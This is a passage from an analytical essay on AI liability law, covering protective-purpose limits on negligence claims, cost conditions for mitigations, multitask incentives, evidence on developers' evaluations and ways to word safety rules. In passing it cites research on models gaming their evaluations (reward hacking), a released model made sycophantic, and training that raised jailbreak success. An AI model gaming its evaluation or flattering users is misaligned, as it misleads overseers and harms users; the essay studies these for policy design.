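| Nothing | No liability for the breach, which did not cause the harm | The same |
| Reduces it | The developer may be liable for the breach | The protective-purpose limit blocks a claim based on the breach |
| Increases it | No liability for the breach, which made the harm less likely | The same |

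The protective-purpose limit changes the result only in the middle row. Where the mitigation has no effect on the other harm, broader wording would not help the injured person. Suppose lawmakers declare that a weapons monitor also exists to prevent overdoses, but the monitor never flags a wrong dose. The user who took an overdose still can't show that the missing monitor made any difference. (A monitor might stop one injury by luck, but courts usually treat that as a coincidence.)

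In the bottom row, obeying the rule may have raised the other risk. In one experiment, training a model to stay calm with irritable users made jailbreaks far more successful. If a law required that training, the victim of a jailbroken model would gain nothing by proving that the developer had skipped it. If the developer had obeyed the law, the victim might argue instead that it should have noticed the side effect and added another safeguard. Obeying the law would not be a complete defense, because courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024).

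A case can also move from one row to another without any change in the law. This may have happened to cases of bad medical advice when Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in 2026. A court would have to test the version the developer should have been running on the day of the injury.

### When does a narrow purpose lead to too little safety?

Let C be the cost of a mitigation, T the expected losses it prevents of the kind the rule targets, and S the expected losses it prevents of other kinds. The mitigation is worth having if C < T + S. A developer that cares only about money, and expects to pay only for losses of the targeted kind, will adopt it only if C < T. It therefore leaves out a worthwhile mitigation whenever

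T < C < T + S.

This is the general form of Porat's railing problem. Suppose a weapons monitor costs $10 million a year and prevents expected losses of $7 million from weapons and $5 million from bad medical advice. If the developer is liable only for the weapons losses, it saves $3 million by leaving the monitor off, but society loses $2 million. If the developer had to pay for both kinds of loss, it would face $12 million in expected damages and would run the monitor.

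S should exclude losses that someone could prevent more cheaply another way. If a separate check on medical answers cost $2 million and prevented the same $5 million of losses, the developer should buy that check. The monitor would then prevent only $7 million of other losses at a cost of $10 million, so the developer would be right to leave it off.

S can also be negative. Suppose a mitigation costs $10 million, prevents $12 million of targeted losses and causes $4 million of other losses. A developer liable only for targeted losses will adopt it, although it reduces total losses by $8 million, which is $2 million less than it costs. A rule with a narrow purpose can therefore lead developers to do too much mitigation as well as too little.

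The condition unrealistically assumes that injured people recover all their losses. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. If people recover only half their losses, a developer liable for both kinds of harm expects to pay $6 million and still leaves the monitor off. In this example, extending liability to medical injuries leads the developer to turn the monitor on only if people recover more than five-sixths of their losses.

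A regulator's fine can fill the gap without any claimant. If the developer expects a fine F with probability p, it complies when

C < T + pF.

Here the expected fine, pF, has to exceed $3 million. California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a fine for one violation would be too small even if the state were certain to impose it. European fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which is $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. A fine of that size would be enough if the chance of its being imposed were slightly more than 1 percent.

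But a large fine enforces bad rules as well as good ones, because it depends on the breach and not on the harm. The regulator also has to guess what the developer believes. If the developer thinks the monitor prevents only $2 million of weapons losses, the expected fine has to exceed $8 million. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find a similar problem with taxes meant to make developers bear the social cost of AI. These taxes do not produce the best outcome when developers disagree about the risk and the regulator can't observe their expectations. They propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to allow public release.

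### Rewarding what is easy to measure

A developer also has to divide its staff, computing power and attention among many risks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied the same problem for employers and workers in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In one of their examples, teachers paid according to students' test scores in basic skills may spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests do not measure.

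In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. The employer pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit of measured performance. The worker shifts effort until a little more would bring the same return in either task. If both tasks draw on the same time and the unmeasured one brings no reward, even a small α shifts all the worker's effort to the measured task.

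The best bonus for the part of a job that is easy to measure can therefore be zero. A homeowner may want a builder to finish on time and work carefully, but only lateness is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if a careless job is worthless to the homeowner, a fixed price is better than a bonus for speed, provided the builder will do some work without a bonus.

In less extreme cases, and ignoring the worker's dislike of uncertain pay, the best reward is

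α = B₁ − dB₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is the unmeasured effort lost for each unit of measured effort gained. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and d is 0.5, the best reward is 6. If work on one task makes the other easier, d is negative. With d at −0.5, the best reward rises to 14.

For an AI rule, lawmakers are in the employer's position and the developer is in the worker's. A penalty tied to one harm may draw engineers away from work on harms the rule does not mention, and d measures the size of this effect. Spillover between mitigations belongs in B₁, not d. For example, jailbreak training is worth more to the public if it also makes a model less sycophantic, even if the company took engineers off a sycophancy project to do it. Experiments on models can measure the spillover, but only the company's budgets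 and staffing records would show that it moved the engineers.

Researchers have also applied the result to AI models. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) warned that training a model to do better on a measurable task may make it worse at a task nobody can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proved from five assumptions that an optimized AI agent will put too little effort into qualities its evaluation does not cover. Neither paper shows how a company responds to a law.

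### Do AI developers neglect what nobody measures?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which scored 186 reports that developers had published with their models. Each report was scored from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (detailed results) on seven subjects. The average score for bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 1.09 the next quarter. Over the same quarters, the average for environmental impact fell from 2.25 to 0.27, then to 0.18. Some quarters included only a few models, but the paper also found declines between successive models from the same company.

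They also held ten interviews with representatives of AI developers. One said that developers often run evaluations only if doing so helps sell the product or affects business metrics, or "if regulation forces us." Another said that companies focus on toxic content because it threatens their reputations. Both answers fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that people put their effort into the tasks they are rewarded for.

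The study by Reuel and colleagues does not show that work on regulated dangers replaced work on bias. It left out evaluations of subjects such as biological weapons, so it could not measure whether effort shifted from one to the other. One interviewee blamed the political climate for the neglect of bias. A company may also run tests without publishing the results.

OpenAI described a clearer case of an unmeasured harm reaching users. In 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please users. The tests before launch generally looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. The company had no specific deployment evaluation for sycophancy. This case shows that a harm can be missed when it isn't measured, but there is no sign that a rule about some other harm had distracted the testers.

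Measurability also affects which dangers a company formally tracks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's framework covers a capability only if the danger meets five criteria, one of which is that the company can measure it. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion, which falls outside the framework, through its Model Spec, investigations of misuse and restrictions on political campaigning. It also created research categories for dangers it did not yet know how to test well.

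Other evidence counts against the theory, or at least against blaming the law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that most developers' frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behavior, while a minority cover unlawful discrimination or child sexual exploitation. But companies chose that focus before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and several added manipulation or misalignment to their frameworks during 2025. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) reports that bias makes up over 44 percent of the risks developers describe, compared with 27 percent of recorded real-world harms. Developers are therefore still considering bias, although describing a risk takes much less work than testing for it.

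No study reviewed here compares a developer's work on unlisted harms before and after a narrow rule took effect. Researchers could do this using SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, by checking whether companies just above it cut their work on harms outside the statute while companies just below it did not. There may be too few such companies for a firm answer.

### A rule for only one company in the chain

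Safety effort can also shift between companies. One company often builds a general model, and another adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) shows mathematically that a weak rule that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe.

A small example shows how. Suppose the builder raises safety from zero to *b*, and the adapter raises it from *b* to *s*. They share the revenue equally, and their profits are

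builder: s − b²  
adapter: s − (s − b)².

With no rule, the builder and the adapter each do best by adding 0.5, so the final safety level is 1. Suppose a law requires the adapter to deliver a safety level of at least 0.8. If the builder adds nothing, the adapter must add all 0.8. The builder's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.8 and the adapter still makes money, but safety falls from 1 to 0.8. Requiring the builder to add 0.5 as well would restore the safety level to 1.

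The model represents safety as a single number, so it can't show effort shifting from preventing one kind of harm to preventing another. It does show that a rule needs to cover the right companies as well as the right harms.

### Five ways to write the rule

Lawmakers who want to protect the user who took an overdose have several options. The wordings in the table are illustrations.

| Type of rule | Possible wording | Could the user rely on a breach? |
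|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | Run a monitor to prevent help with biological weapons | No |
| List of purposes | Run a monitor to prevent help with biological weapons and dangerous medical advice | Yes, if the monitor would have caught the dose |
| General duty of care | Take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable injuries from your models | Yes, if a careful developer would have prevented it |
| Duty to look for unlisted risks | Test for serious dangers that this law does not name, and act on the results | Yes, if a proper search would have led to a fix |
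| Strict liability | Pay for injuries your models cause | No breach needed |

The main argument for a **narrow rule** is clarity. A developer knows whether it has run the monitor, and an inspector can check. A narrow purpose also leaves companies free to improve their safeguards. If Anthropic had been liable for every injury that its old biology classifier would have prevented, it might have kept blocking harmless health questions. The main objection is the gap between T and T + S. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) adds that specific rules can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking.

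**A list of purposes** closes part of the gap. It spares judges from guessing what lawmakers wanted, and in the earlier example it moves $5 million from S to T. But any omission then looks deliberate. If a law names weapons and medical advice, a developer sued over a suicide will argue that lawmakers chose to leave suicide out. New harms may not fit existing categories either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that emotional dependence on AI and AI-induced psychosis do not fit neatly under "misuse" or "unintended behavior." Lawmakers should also check for side effects before adding a purpose. If a monitor prevents overdoses only by blocking many safe answers, naming overdoses gives developers a reason to keep blocking those answers.

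A general duty of care does not require lawmakers to predict the harm, but it leaves the law uncertain. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a case can take years and that most claims settle before judgment, so courts may set few precedents while the technology changes quickly. Different states may also reach different answers.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with broad principles, having regulators closely supervise how developers apply them, and moving towards specific rules over time. They assume that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new and that developers are best placed to improve them. Those assumptions now fit some dangers better than others. Companies have run classifiers to prevent help with weapons for more than a year and can measure how often they fail, so a specific rule makes sense for that danger, while a principle suits emotional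 dependence better.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification of developers by private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees. Nobody could sue certified developers in tort over customers' misuse of their models. Developers would have a clear standard to meet, but a victim of misuse would lose a claim even if the certifier had overlooked the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that conditional protection of this kind reduces the incentive to do more than the standard requires.

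### Making developers look

Broad liability may also discourage a developer from studying its own models. Suppose an undiscovered fault will cause $5 million of injuries, and repairing it would cost $2 million. Without an internal test, injured people can prove only a fifth of their losses, so the developer expects to pay $1 million. If it runs the test, the results would let them prove four-fifths, or $4 million, so the developer would repair the fault instead. The repair would prevent $5 million of injuries but leave the developer $1 million worse off than if it had not run the test.

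A duty to look for unlisted risks deals with this directly. In the example, the developer would save money by looking if the expected penalty for not looking were more than $1 million plus the cost of the test. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer loses a case and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent investigators.

A duty to search for dangers the law does not name could also help injured people prove causation. It is hard to prove that more testing would have prevented a particular injury, but Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the standard of proof, citing Judge Guido Calabresi's opinion in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). If an act was wrongful because it made a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident happened, a jury may find that the act caused it. This reasoning helps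 only when the injury is the type of harm that made the act wrongful. A developer that skipped a required weapons test could answer an overdose claim by saying that the test was not meant to prevent overdoses. That answer is much weaker under the broader duty.

The objection is that a search has no obvious end. A regulator may struggle to tell a diligent search from a superficial one, and developers told Reuel and colleagues that good tests do not exist for most of the social effects they studied. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even the California and New York laws leave companies wide discretion over what to report about internal use. Outside auditors could check the search, at additional cost.

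### Paying for every injury

Strict liability would make the developer account for T + S without anyone having to list the harms or identify a precaution the developer failed to take. Weil argues that this matters most for dangers that current science can't predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan responds that a court can find the decision to release a model with such dangers careless in itself.

His stronger objection concerns disasters that would cost more than the developer could pay. He imagines a company with $5 billion in assets and a possible disaster costing $200 billion. The company can choose among three sets of precautions. The last two columns show totals calculated from his figures, in millions of dollars.

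| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected damages for the company | Cost plus expected losses for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Under strict liability the company chooses the basic precautions, because it can never pay more than it owns. Under negligence it can avoid liability by taking enough care. If courts accept the advanced precautions as enough, the company pays $50 million for them, which is less than the $60 million it would face with the basic ones. But if courts require the comprehensive precautions, it would have to spend $200 million, and the basic ones are again cheaper. In this example, negligence therefore does better than strict liability but still doesn't produce the safest choice. For that, a regulator would have to require the comprehensive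 precautions and back the requirement with an expected fine of more than $140 million.

Strict liability may also reward a developer for making harm harder to trace. If a company publishes a model's weights, the victim of a cyberattack often cannot prove which model the attacker used. Negligence law has the same weakness, but under it a court could also find that the company was careless to publish the weights.

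### Combining a narrow rule with a duty to look

Lawmakers can combine these approaches. For a mature safeguard such as a weapons monitor, they could require the monitor, name weapons as its purpose, and set a fine large enough to deter violations. A separate provision could require developers to test which other serious injuries the monitor prevents, and to repeat the test before narrowing the monitor. If the test showed that the monitor stopped many overdoses, the developer would have to keep that protection or replace it with something cheaper and more precise. The user's injury would then fall within the purpose of the second provision, and the monitor's purpose could stay narrow.

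It is hard to decide how the law should treat a company's test results. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that a legislature could treat investigating and documenting risks as evidence of care, so that companies have less reason to fear doing so. Such evidence should count for little if the company found a danger and ignored it. Going further and keeping the results out of court would encourage more testing but also take away the user's best evidence.
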